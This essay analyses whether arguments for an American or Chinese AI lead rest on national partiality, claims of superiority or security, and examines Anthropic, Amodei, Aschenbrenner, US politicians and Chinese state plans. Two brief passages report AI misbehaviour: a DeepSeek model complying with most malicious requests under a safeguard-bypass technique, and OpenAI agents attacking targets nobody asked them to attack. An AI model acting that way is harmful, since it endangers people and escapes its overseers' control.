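# National partiality and claims of superior national values in arguments for an AI lead

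## Favouring one's own country and claiming it would lead better

Some people in both the United States and China argue that their own country must lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI). This can mean that a country has a right to look after itself, and that its citizens may care specially about one another's safety and prosperity and want to come out ahead. It can also mean that everyone, including foreigners, would be better off if that country led than if its rival did. People in either country can hold either view about their own. Many hold both, which is reasonable as long as they know which one they are relying on at a given point.

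The word "lead" is also vague. An AI lead means having markedly more capable AI than any rival, and anyone arguing for one should say in which capabilities, by how much and for how long. A six-month lead in writing software would have very different consequences from a ten-year lead in autonomous weapons, and good reasons for wanting the first may not be reasons for wanting the second.

The distinction between favouring one's own country and claiming it would lead better predates AI. In *Is Patriotism a Virtue?*, the philosopher MacIntyre (1984) separated patriotism from the attitude of people who back their nation because they believe it champions some great ideal. His examples come from the First World War. Max Weber wanted support for Imperial Germany on the grounds that its cause was that of *Kultur*, and Émile Durkheim wanted support for France on the grounds that its cause was that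 of civilisation. If such an argument succeeds, it gives a Swede as much reason to take sides as a German or a Frenchman, whereas only the French can be patriotic about France.

### Reasons for some people and reasons for everyone

Philosophers describe this difference as one between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons. An agent-relative reason, such as "it is my country", holds for some people because of their relation to the thing at stake, while an agent-neutral reason holds for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains the distinction with a phone call. Suppose Anna has a reason to ring a friend because the call would make the friend happy. If all that matters is that the call would make someone happy, the reason is agent-neutral, and Anna would have just as good a reason to ring a stranger who would enjoy the call as much. If it matters that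 this is her friend, the reason is agent-relative.

The philosopher Philip Pettit suggests testing a reason by trying to state it in full without a pronoun that refers back to the person who has it. "A US lead would bring better medicine to 340 million people" passes. "A US lead would bring better medicine to my compatriots" does not, although the people and the medicine are the same. The pronoun makes this a reason only for Americans, whereas anyone could have the first one. William Godwin, an early consequentialist, thought the pronoun should count for nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty* quotes him asking "What magic is there in the pronoun 'my'" that could justify overturning an impartial verdict. Later philosophers have defended partiality against him in several ways.

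The rule "everyone may favour their own country" is agent-relative, though it is often mistaken for an impartial rule because it applies to everyone. Derek Parfit, who introduced the terms "agent-neutral" and "agent-relative", wrote that an agent-neutral theory gives all people common aims, while an agent-relative theory gives different people different aims. Egoism, for example, is agent-relative because it tells everyone to pursue their own welfare, which is a different aim for each person. An American who says "I would grant the Chinese the same right" is being consistent, which has some value, but has not yet given a Chinese or Brazilian person any reason to want America to win.

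### Three claims

The partiality claim is that a country or its citizens may, or should, give their own country's interests extra weight. Lange's *The Ethics of Partiality* distinguishes permissions to choose an outcome that is worse overall from duties to put certain people first. An American who is merely permitted to favour America does nothing wrong by backing whichever lead is best for the world, but if Americans have a duty to favour America, the same choice could let their compatriots down.

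Neither version implies that Americans, or Chinese, are worth more than other people. As McMahan explains in *The Limits of National Partiality*, a person who defends national partiality can accept that everyone has equal worth but hold that how one person ought to treat another also depends on the relation between them. Parents who put their own children first need not think less of the neighbours' children. In *The justification of national partiality* (1997), Thomas Hurka considers whether nationality is a relation that justifies partiality, or whether everyone ought to care equally about the members of all nations. This is a moral question that no forecast about AI will answer.

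McMahan also dismisses as not worth discussing a cruder view, on which our nation may favour itself but others may not: "Their duty is to submit to us." Few people would endorse it in those words, but it is easy to adopt without noticing. A speaker who treats American self-preference as natural and Chinese self-preference as sinister (or the reverse) either has adopted this view or is relying on a further belief about what the other country would do with its power. That belief may be true, but it is a different kind of claim and needs its own support.

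That support belongs to the superiority claim, which holds that one country's lead would be better if we count everyone's interests equally. The claim compares two futures, not how admirable two peoples are or which country is the better place to live, since a country could treat its own citizens well and use an AI lead badly abroad.

The security claim is that a country needs AI capability so that a rival cannot attack or coerce it. This claim depends on either partiality or superiority, though people often present it as independent of both. The differences between those two claims help explain why.

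### How partiality and superiority differ

Partiality towards America can give an American engineer a reason to choose one job offer over another, but not a Kenyan engineer with the same offers. The claim that America would lead better, if true, gives both of them a reason. It also gives one to a Chinese engineer, a consequence that people who make the claim rarely dwell on. The Chinese engineer may also have reasons of partiality towards China, which could outweigh it. But anyone who asserts that a US lead would be better for all has to accept that Chinese citizens have some reason to welcome it, and that Americans would have some reason to welcome a Chinese lead if China were the country that would lead better.

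Citizens of rival countries can both be right to favour their own. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whose view is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Patriotism* (2009), holds that within limits it is good for an American to put American interests first, and equally good for a Cuban to put Cuban interests first. This does not make truth relative. If Chinese citizens have a reason to favour China, an American who denies that they have it is mistaken. The two sides may still conflict, since two people can each be entitled to pursue the same prize. But a US lead and a Chinese lead cannot each be better than the other. At most one of those claims is true, and both could be false, because the two leads might be equally good. Tolstoy called patriotism stupid because every patriot thinks his own country the best and only one country can be. His objection fails against patriotism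 in general, since a person can love a country without ranking it first, but it is correct about rival claims of superiority.

The two claims are also open to different objections. Evidence that a country's leaders planned to keep the medical benefits of AI at home and use their advantage to pressure smaller neighbours would badly damage the claim that the country's lead was best for the world, but it would leave the partiality claim largely unaffected. MacIntyre concedes that the strong patriotism he describes might sometimes require people to support a national enterprise even when it is not in the best interests of mankind. Refuting the partiality claim requires a moral argument, either that nationality does not justify favouring anyone or that it does not justify this much favouritism.

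A patriot's case for an AI lead assumes that the lead would be good for the country, which is a factual claim and might be false. If racing for the lead made a serious accident more likely, and the country's own citizens stood to suffer most, partiality would count against the race. Partiality may also cover only some of fellow citizens' interests. *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* uses the example of a colleague: I may have special reason to help a colleague at work, even at some cost to others, but no special reason to further the colleague's athletic ambitions. Similarly, an American might have special reason to protect other Americans' safety and livelihoods, but none to satisfy their wish to be number one.

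Someone making the partiality claim asks very little of people in a third country such as Brazil. McMahan describes the ties that justify partiality as objective features of the world, which people can in principle recognise from any point of view. A Brazilian can therefore grant that Americans have a reason to favour America without acquiring that reason, and can still put Brazil first, perhaps by playing the two powers off against each other. Someone making the superiority claim asks much more of Brazilians, who would have to agree with it and possibly help, for example by joining export restrictions or accepting long dependence on one country's systems. In return, that person owes Brazilians an argument in which Brazilian interests count in full.

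### Security on either footing

A security argument for an AI lead can rest on partiality, on the grounds that a country may protect its own people from attack. MacIntyre treats a threat to a community's survival as one of the cases where patriotism and impartial morality conflict, and says that patriotism in such cases entails a willingness to go to war. Many people who reject national favouritism in trade or aid would still accept it in defence. But the rival has an equally good claim, and it is hard to satisfy both. A US lead big enough to guarantee that China could never coerce America might well be big enough for America to coerce China. Each country could then reasonably fear the other's lead, and no outcome would relieve both fears.

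The same claim can rest on impartial grounds. Coercion is bad for whoever suffers it, so Brazilians, like people everywhere, have a reason to want countries to be able to resist it. But that reason applies to China as much as to the United States, so it does not support a lead for either. To argue for one country's lead, the speaker has to add that the other is more likely to attack or bully. This is a claim of superior conduct, and evidence can count for or against it.

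A country might be secure without leading in AI, either because its capabilities match its rival's or because it has good defences and somewhat weaker AI. Someone who argues for a lead on security grounds has to explain why neither would be enough.

### The break-even weight

The example below shows in numbers how much partiality a given preference requires. The populations are roughly real, but the payoffs are invented. Each person gets a certain number of units of benefit depending on which country leads.

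| | People (billions) | Units each under a US lead | Units each under a Chinese lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 0.34 | 10 | 2 |
| Chinese | 1.41 | 1 | 6 |
| Everyone else | 6.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Total (billions of units) | | 24.31 | 28.64 |

An impartial judge adds up the units and prefers the Chinese lead, 28.64 to 24.31. Everyone else gets 3 units in both cases, so the difference comes only from the two countries. Each American has 8 units at stake and each Chinese person only 5, but there are about four times as many Chinese people.

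If a judge counts each unit to an American *w* times, the US lead scores 3.4*w* + 20.91 and the Chinese lead 0.68*w* + 27.96. The two are equal when 2.72*w* = 7.05, which gives a *w* of about 2.6. This break-even weight is the extra weight a judge must give compatriots before preferring their own country's lead. It equals what everyone else loses from that lead divided by what compatriots gain from it. If the break-even weight is 1 or below, the judge needs no partiality. An American who backs the US lead on these figures needs a weight above 2.6, and cannot honestly also claim that the lead is best for the world. A Chinese judge's break-even weight for the Chinese lead is 2.72 divided by 7.05, or about 0.4, so that judge can support it either as a patriot or as an impartial observer.

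Nothing in the method favours China. If the payoffs are reversed, so that each group gets under a US lead what it got under a Chinese one and vice versa, the totals become 28.64 for the US lead and 24.31 for the Chinese, and the impartial judge prefers the US lead. That case is odd because each country does better when its rival leads. A more natural variation keeps the original table but gives everyone else 4 units under a US lead instead of 3. The US total rises to 30.81, and the impartial judge again prefers the US lead. The Chinese judge then needs partiality to prefer a Chinese lead, with a break-even weight of about 1.3. An increase of two-thirds of a unit per person in third countries would be enough to close the original gap, because nearly four-fifths of the world's people live there. With real forecasts instead of invented ones, small disagreements about what happens to third countries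 could easily settle the impartial comparison.

Lange describes a plausible case of permissible partiality in which someone gives a long-term friend two units of happiness when the same effort would have given a stranger five. This requires giving the friend's happiness at least 2.5 times the weight of the stranger's. The American judge in the table would have to give a slightly higher weight, 2.6, to 340 million people, nearly all of them strangers.

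In *A World Trading System For Whom?*, the economists Adão, Becko and colleagues (2025) used tariffs to estimate the weight that governments implicitly give to foreigners' incomes. They compared the tariffs that countries actually set in 2001 with those a purely self-interested country would set, and inferred from the difference how far each country took its trading partners' incomes into account. On average, a dollar to a foreigner counted for 0.75 of a dollar to a resident, a weight on compatriots of about 1.33. That weight would put the Chinese judge in the second variation just over the threshold, but leave the American judge in the original table far short. The economists call this "as-if" altruism, because trade rules or fear of retaliation could produce the same tariffs in countries that care nothing for foreigners. The estimate therefore does not measure goodwill, and it does not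 show what weight would be right.

An older estimate, from 2002, is very different. In *Why World Redistribution Fails*, Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki calculated from the size of American foreign aid that either the United States valued the welfare of people in the poorest countries at as little as 1/2000 of an American's, or its policy assumed that nearly all the aid would be wasted. The figure is the product of how much the United States values foreigners' welfare and how much of the money it expects to reach them, and the aid budget alone is not enough to separate the two.

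Preferences about AI have the same ambiguity. An American who rejects the Chinese lead in the table may be relying on partiality, weighting compatriots at 3. Or they may weight everyone equally and rely on a superiority claim with different numbers, because they don't believe a Chinese lead would give the Chinese people 6 units each. To find out which, one has to ask what they expect each lead to do, and for whom, before asking which lead they want.

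The extra weight given to compatriots is a limited tool because it applies the same multiplier to every kind of benefit, whether a compatriot's survival or a slight increase in a compatriot's income. It also leaves out rights. It may be acceptable to favour compatriots when distributing benefits, but still wrong to harm foreigners to obtain those benefits.

### What goes wrong when the claims run together

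An American official might ask Brazil to stop selling a component to China, arguing that a US lead would be better for everyone. When the Brazilian minister asks what Brazil would get from a US lead and what it would get from a Chinese one, the official replies that any country has a right to put its own people first. That may be true, but it gives Brazil no reason to stop the sales, and if anything it suggests that Brazil should continue them. A Chinese official urging Brazil to build its public services on Chinese AI could make the same switch, from the common good of humanity to China's right to develop.

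People who argue this way use the strengths of both claims without meeting the demands of either. Partiality needs little proof, since people can favour their own country without comparing two futures. Superiority, if shown, gives everyone a reason to accept the argument, including Brazilians. The official in the example has to choose between them. If the argument rests on partiality, it is an argument for Americans, and Brazilians will want to know what they get in exchange for their lost sales. If it rests on superiority, the official has to answer the minister's question while counting Americans and Brazilians equally.

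## Sorting the premises of American arguments

The Brazilian minister asked what a US lead would do for Brazil. Most published arguments for an AI lead mix appeals to national partiality, superior values and security, so it helps to consider that question separately for each premise.

### The procedure

An analyst first writes out the argument's conclusion, including the scope, size and length of the lead it calls for, and then lists the premises, adding any that the argument needs but the writer left out. The analyst asks "better for whom?" of each premise and uses the answer to label it partiality, superiority or security, noting whose security is at stake. A premise with more than one answer is mixed and should be split if possible. Plain facts, such as how many advanced chips China can make, need no label and stay in the argument throughout.

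The last step is to delete every premise with one label, check whether the conclusion still follows from the rest, then restore those premises and repeat with another label. This assumes the premises are true and tests only which of them the conclusion depends on.

Suppose an American senator says that the United States must stay two years ahead of China in AI because American workers should get the new jobs, because China could otherwise shut down American power grids, and because AI will cure cancer. The claim about jobs is a partiality premise, and the claim about power grids is a security premise. The claim about cancer is a reason to develop AI, but it doesn't support an American lead unless the senator adds a superiority premise, such as that the cure would come sooner or reach more people if America led. Without that premise, only the claims about jobs and power grids support a two-year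 lead, even though the speech seemed to be partly about the good of humanity.

If a conclusion still follows without its partiality premises, foreigners may have a reason to accept it. If it still follows without its superiority premises, compatriots have a reason to accept it even if they doubt that their country's lead is best for the world. When both are true, the conclusion has two independent arguments, and its defenders may use both, but a conclusion that needs both kinds of premise will persuade only people who accept both. Often the remaining premises support only a weaker conclusion, such as one in favor of a shorter lead or a lead for a different country.

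### Words that change the beneficiary

Readers cannot easily tell whom an AI lead would benefit when the beneficiary changes partway through an argument, often because "we" changes meaning. One example is *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In some sentences "we" means Anthropic, which is setting out two scenarios. In others it means the Americans who have let Chinese laboratories stay close behind, or the democracies whose computer systems China's ruling Communist Party is trying to penetrate. A South Korean reader belongs only to the last of these groups, but could easily feel included in a plan for an American lead.

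"The free world" has a similar effect. The Wall Street Journal opinion article *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025) opens with the premise that the United States must lead in AI to preserve national security. The next sentence refers to an advantage for "the U.S. and the free world" without explaining how an American advantage becomes one for the rest of the free world. The phrase also leaves out everyone who lives under an unfree government.

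"Democracies" can mean a kind of government or a group of countries on the speaker's side. An impartial argument can use the first meaning, since anyone might have reason to prefer that elected governments control powerful technology. In its statement *Paris AI Summit*, Anthropic endorsed developing AI for "the benefit of humanity" and, two sentences later, named the need for "democracies to keep the lead". To tell which meaning a writer intends, one can ask whether the writer would be equally satisfied if India held the lead.

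Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises the passage. The United States is part of the world, so an impartial reader learns nothing from the separate mention, but an American reader learns of a special stake. The phrase is harmless if the writer supports both claims, but it misleads if the evidence is about American power grids and the reader takes it as evidence about the world. Writing a separate sentence for each claim shows whether both have support.

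### Anthropic's case for a lead of 12 to 24 months

In the 2028 paper, published in May 2026, Anthropic sets an unusually exact goal. It wants the best American models to be 12 to 24 months ahead of the best Chinese ones by 2028, and it estimated the gap at the time of publication at several months or more. To reach that goal, it wants American policymakers to tighten controls on chip exports, stop Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American ones (a practice called distillation), and promote American AI abroad. Anthropic is less clear about how long the lead should last. It calls the lead "near-term", but in its good scenario the lead is still growing in 2028, and it describes the competition as having no finish line.

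| Premise | Better for whom? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Elected governments, not authoritarian ones, should shape the rules for AI | Everyone who lives under the rules | Superiority |
| A CCP lead would make repression cheaper and help other autocrats copy it | Chinese citizens and the subjects of those autocrats | Superiority |
| A close race pushes companies and governments to neglect safety | Everyone | Superiority, if the likely alternative leader is less careful |
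| If the CCP had the best model first, it could break further into American infrastructure | Americans | Security |
| An overwhelming American advantage deters aggression | Americans, their allies and perhaps others | Security |
| A large lead gives Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade | Possibly everyone on AI governance, mainly Americans on trade | Mixed |
| American AI becomes the backbone of the world economy | American sellers and foreign buyers | Mixed |
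| Chinese labs copy American models at American expense | American companies, including Anthropic | Partiality |

The premise about a close race is impartial, but it alone gives no reason to prefer an American lead, because a wide Chinese lead would also end the close race. To support an American lead in particular, Anthropic cites evidence that Chinese labs take fewer precautions. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites an American government test in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

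If we delete the partiality premise, the argument barely changes. Anthropic complains that distillation lets Chinese labs "free-ride" on American investment, which is a real grievance for the companies concerned. But distillation also narrows the gap, and that remains a reason to stop it. The argument doesn't need the American share of the export revenue either. Anthropic stands to profit from these policies, which is a reason to check its evidence carefully, but its argument does not use those profits as a premise.

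Removing the security premises weakens the argument more, though the conclusion mostly survives. The premise about rules supports a lead long enough for elected governments to agree on rules, and the premise about safety supports a lead wide enough for American labs to take precautions without being overtaken. The premise about repression is different, because repression depends on what the CCP's own systems can do, however far ahead the American ones are. On Anthropic's timetable, Chinese labs would match the American models of 2028 by 2029 or 2030. A lead of that size would therefore delay automated repression in China but not prevent it.

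Without the superiority premises, only a security claim remains. China could make the same claim, and it may not require a lead of 12 to 24 months. In Anthropic's bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind and democracies "enjoy no security advantages over China", but a country can lack an advantage and still be safe. Anthropic also imagines Chinese military hackers gaining access to infrastructure in the United States and most other countries, which would harm nearly everyone. That supports better cyber defence, but it supports a long American lead only if better defence is impossible without one.

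The paper is therefore mainly a superiority argument, with a security argument beside it. Anthropic presents it that way when it writes that it is concerned with "risks to humanity" from any powerful authoritarian system that has frontier AI. Its argument then has to count Chinese people in full, including any harm to them from getting AI later. Anthropic expects AI to bring astonishing advances in medicine, and it would prefer that China get comparable systems a year or two late. Some of the benefits might reach Chinese patients anyway, for example through imported drugs. But Anthropic does not let people in China use its models, and Chhabra (2025) testified to the US Senate that it also bars companies anywhere that are majority-owned by entities headquartered in China. The delay might well be better for Chinese people on balance if it spared them worse repression. Anthropic writes that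 it does not seek to undermine their interests, but it does not estimate how much the delay would harm them.

Anthropic's argument also moves from "democracies" to "the United States". Anthropic credits the chip industries of Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands with part of the existing advantage, yet in its good scenario every lab at the frontier is American. A factual premise can explain this without partiality. Anthropic describes the United States and China as the only countries with well-funded, highly talented labs competing at the frontier, so in practice a democratic lead would be an American one. The argument therefore supports America on the condition that it is a democracy and able to lead. Anthropic leaves open how the other democracies would help to set the rules. It imagines a coalition that shapes global norms and attracts more members as the American lead grows,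 but proposes no procedure by which the Dutch or Japanese government, for example, could outvote the United States.

In Anthropic's bad scenario, cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries and give the CCP "significant influence over those markets". In its good scenario, the world economy runs on American AI, and Anthropic describes the result as growth at home and abroad. A customer in a third country, such as a Nigerian bank, would depend on a foreign supplier in both scenarios. The argument therefore needs the premise that American influence would be gentler, which is a claim of superiority, and Anthropic should state it.

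The same company has also used openly national terms, with Chhabra saying in the Senate testimony that AI companies have a responsibility to put "America's national security first". This is consistent with caring about humanity as long as American security and the good of humanity never conflict. If they did, a company that put American security first could no longer give the good of humanity as its deciding reason.

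### From Aschenbrenner to Amodei

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that authoritarian rulers could use superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to conquer the world and completely control their own populations. He also argued that every month of lead would help safety, because both sides would abandon caution in a tight race. Most of the case is impartial on its face, because the harms it describes would fall on conquered peoples, the dictators' own subjects and, in an accident, potentially anyone.

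Elsewhere in the series, Aschenbrenner insisted that America must control the core infrastructure for the most advanced AI. The free world's interests support that conclusion only with a further premise, either that only America could control the infrastructure or that it could best be trusted to do so. Without the superiority premises, the remaining argument is that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. That is a reason for any country to want it first, and Chinese strategists could make the same argument. Some of the chapter is also out of date, since Aschenbrenner wrote that the CCP had yet to "wake up" to the technology, whereas two years later Anthropic described Chinese labs close behind the American ones and a military already buying their models.

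In his September 2026 essay, Amodei used many of the same premises to argue for slowing down. He proposed that AI companies admit independent evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. But he also wrote, in a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), that any slowdown must be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the CCP. A 12-month lead would thus allow at most 12 months of extra caution.

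Amodei gave several reasons for the limit. He argued that projects linked to the CCP would risk losing control of AI, a risk that American companies are "carefully preventing". This is a superiority premise, since everyone would suffer from such an accident. Even if those projects avoided an accident, he argued, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. This is a security premise on behalf of democracies, and it becomes a superiority premise only if Chinese domination would be worse for the world than American domination. Amodei also promised that pacing need not sacrifice the companies' "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", which will reassure Americans and shareholders but gives a Brazilian no reason to support the limit.

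The argument for the limit holds without the promise about commercial advantage and the American lead. It also holds without the military premise if Chinese labs are less careful, because a Chinese project that led without pacing itself would endanger everyone. The comparison of carefulness is therefore very important. Shultz calls the claim about American companies untrue, citing dangerous behaviour that OpenAI had just disclosed in its own models. Amodei's essay also provides evidence against the claim. It describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and says that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If neither side is careful, the premise about carefulness no longer favours an American lead, though the military premise would still support the limit for citizens of democracies.

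Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei moves from "China is authoritarian" to "China would dominate democracies" with too few steps. He asks which capability would give one side power over the other, and whether countermeasures would work. His objection to the security premise applies even if the reader cares only about Americans.

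In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He again asked the United States to keep its export controls while coordinating with China on safety. His rule is about a type of government, so it would apply to Russia as much as to China, and to the United States if it became authoritarian.

### Openly partial statements

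Politicians speaking to American voters often do not mention the rest of the world, which makes their arguments easier to sort. The day after Amodei's call for a slowdown, a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down. According to an Associated Press report carried by ABC11, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He did not mention what losing would mean for other countries. The remark is a partiality premise for Americans, and Xi Jinping could use the same premise for China. Trump also suggested that winning would help to deal with AI's risks. That could become a superiority premise, but he did not explain how winning would help, or whom. Later that month, he and technology executives met at the White House and agreed on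 terms that Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves.

In the same ABC11 report, Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson called losing America's edge over China a "national security threat", which is plainly a security premise. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted to slow development down "in order to protect the American people". Jeffries and Trump both appealed to Americans' interests but reached opposite conclusions about speed because they disagreed about what would harm Americans most.

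Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, changed his emphasis during 2026. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that in June he described a Chinese lead as the biggest AI risk facing America, which is openly a claim about the United States. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that in September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. In that remark he did not say who would benefit from an American lead, so an American may hear a warning about national survival and a European a warning about the fate of the world. Amodei wrote that he agreed with Bessent, and he named both the United States and the world as beneficiaries.

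By November, Bessent was describing a new dialogue with Beijing on the risks of superintelligence. "Our interests will not always coincide," he said in remarks reported in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). The dialogue covers testing advanced models and communicating about serious incidents, but includes no commitment to slow down. In this speech Bessent treated China as a country with its own interests and looked for risks that both governments would want to avoid. He did not need to claim that an American lead was good for China, because he could speak openly for the United States and still offer China something.

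The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, is also openly national. Anthropic quotes one of its aims, "promoting the export of the American AI technology stack", which means selling American chips, models and software abroad as a package. These exports clearly benefit the United States. Foreign buyers may benefit too, since they choose to buy, but that does not make the American package better for them than a cheaper Chinese one. The premise about exports therefore expresses partiality toward the United States. *Winning the Race* would need to compare the package with the Chinese alternative to turn that premise into a claim of superiority.

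American companies have used the same language with the government. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts.

### The charge that Amodei's case is nationalism

Amodei's arguments are harder to classify, and critics have accused him of nationalism. The most direct attack is *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, in the American political magazine Current Affairs. It responds to an earlier essay in which Amodei proposed that democracies form an "entente" to develop powerful AI before autocracies do. The magazine accuses him of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and of seeing China as an existential threat rather than a country of people with the same basic desires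 and fears as Americans.

Its main argument distinguishes authoritarian states from aggressive ones. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the CCP's AI-enabled repression. The magazine replies that repression is an internal matter, and that a country can be repressive at home without threatening anyone abroad. It argues that a country's danger should be judged by its conduct beyond its borders, and that the American record there is far worse than China's, from Vietnam to the wars after 2001 and the recent seizure of Venezuela's president. It adds that an arms race would be very profitable for Amodei's company, and that two armed blocs could stumble into a world war.

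Amodei and Anthropic could reply, based on their texts, that they object to a form of government. Anthropic's paper attributes the danger to "any powerful authoritarian political systems", professes deep respect for the Chinese people and supports safety talks with Chinese experts. Amodei has also asked for limits on what democracies do with AI. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, on his mid-2026 policy essay, lists accountability rules for autonomous weapons, a ban on using them at home, and closing the loophole that allows mass surveillance with data bought from commercial brokers. He would have little reason to ask for these limits if he simply wanted his country to be strong.

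Sorting the premises also helps to explain the concession that the magazine finds strange. The suffering of Chinese citizens would be beside the point if Amodei were arguing only that China threatens Americans, but it is directly relevant to a superiority argument. The magazine reads the passage as a security argument and rightly finds a gap in it, because for that argument Amodei needs evidence about how the CCP would act abroad, and its treatment of its own citizens is at best indirect evidence. Anthropic's later paper offers some evidence of the CCP's conduct abroad, including hacking and the sale of surveillance technology to other autocracies.

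The reply is weaker on America's conduct abroad. A ban on the domestic use of autonomous weapons and limits on domestic surveillance protect Americans from their own government, but the worry in Current Affairs is about people in Venezuela, Iran or Greenland. Accountability rules for autonomous weapons might protect some of them, depending on what the rules require, but a foreigner who fears American power would want much more. Shultz makes the related point that the United States is already using AI in war, with Anthropic's support, while Amodei warns of what China might do.

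Shultz also noticed a small slip in a television interview. Asked about a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons, Amodei said that "even the Chinese don't want that". His written texts mostly distinguish the CCP from the Chinese people, but "even the Chinese" treats them as one and implies that their opposition to bioterrorism is surprising. One spoken phrase is weak evidence of what a person believes, but this is the sort of phrase that makes Chinese readers doubt the written disclaimers.

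Whether the charge succeeds depends on what "nationalism" means. If it means giving Americans' interests extra weight, the charge does not apply to the main argument, which does not depend on favoring Americans. If it means trusting one's own country too readily, the charge could be correct, and a disclaimer about the Chinese people would not rebut it. To rebut it, Amodei would have to show that a powerful American government, with the record the magazine describes, would treat foreigners better than the CCP would.

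## Sorting the premises of Chinese arguments

Chinese officials tell Chinese scientists that the country must become a leader in science and technology, and they tell foreign governments that no country should dominate AI. They do not usually tell foreigners that China ought to win an AI race. Anthropic put its whole case into one paper, but the premises of the Chinese case are spread across plans and speeches written for different audiences.

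### Plans and speeches for a Chinese audience

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI plan, which Rogier Creemers, Graham Webster, Paul Triolo and Elsa Kania translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The plan is dated, since the State Council admitted in it that China still lacked major original results in core algorithms and high-end chips. But the State Council was unusually frank about why China wanted to lead. The plan's goals include building "China's first-mover advantage", protecting national security and achieving "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", the party's phrase for restoring the standing that China lost to foreign powers in the nineteenth century.

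The State Council wanted Chinese AI to reach "world-leading levels" by 2030, which would make China, in the English translation, "the world's primary AI innovation center". But Chinese has no articles, and the word *zhuyao* can mean either "primary" or "major", so the State Council may have meant one major centre among several. Still, its talk of occupying the "commanding heights" of AI technology suggests an advantage over rivals.

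Competitiveness and rejuvenation are partiality premises, and national security is a security premise. One passage is harder to label. The State Council expected AI to help the authorities "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so keep society stable. Stability may well benefit Chinese citizens, but they are also the people being observed, and only the government is certain to benefit. The universal premises amount to little more than contributions to global AI and to humanity's sustainable development. The case for a Chinese lead is just as strong without them, but removing the national premises would leave no reason for China to lead rather than another country, such as Canada.

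President Xi Jinping still speaks this way at home. In a speech to Chinese scientists on 8 July 2026, he said that scientific strength was increasingly "the core competitiveness of nations" and that China was rapidly turning from a participant into "a pioneer and leader", according to Manoj Kewalramani's translation in Tracking People's Daily, *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement*. He also wanted China to publicise its proposals abroad and gain more "discourse power" over international rules, meaning more influence over the terms in which other countries discuss a subject. The state news agency's English report, Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026), includes the words "pioneer and leader" but omits the remarks about competitiveness and discourse power. Any summary leaves things out, but foreigners relying on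 this one would miss Xi's aim of gaining more influence over international rules.

Xi's most repeated premise is self-reliance, and it supports less than it seems to. A country that makes its own chips can't be cut off by a supplier, which is a serious worry for China while the United States restricts chip sales. China's approach to AI also reflects an older history, described in *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026), in which science and technology helped save the country from foreign attack and collapse at home.

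Self-reliance, like other security premises, is a reason for China to have AI capability, but not necessarily to be ahead of other countries. The argument that China should lead therefore still depends on the premises about competitiveness and national rejuvenation.

Chinese officials also use "security" in a broader sense than in the security claim. *Why China Will Rule AI* (Gardels, 2026) quotes the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warning that AI-made rumours threaten "our political security, institutional security, and ideological security". Foreign disinformation can harm ordinary Chinese people, but ideological security means protecting the party's doctrine from competing ideas, including those of Chinese citizens. A premise about ideological security therefore concerns the safety of the CCP's rule, and a Chinese reader who cares a great deal about China's safety could still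 reject it.

### Plans and speeches for foreigners

The texts for foreign audiences have a different conclusion. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) proposes that every country, regardless of size or political system, should have an equal right to build and use AI. It calls for a greater voice for developing countries and opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", as well as the use of AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries. These premises are universal, and as rules they would bind China too. They also suited China, since the United States tightened its restrictions on chip sales to China in the same week, but that does not make them false. Without the universal premises, China's interest in buying chips would not give other countries, such as Laos, any right to AI.

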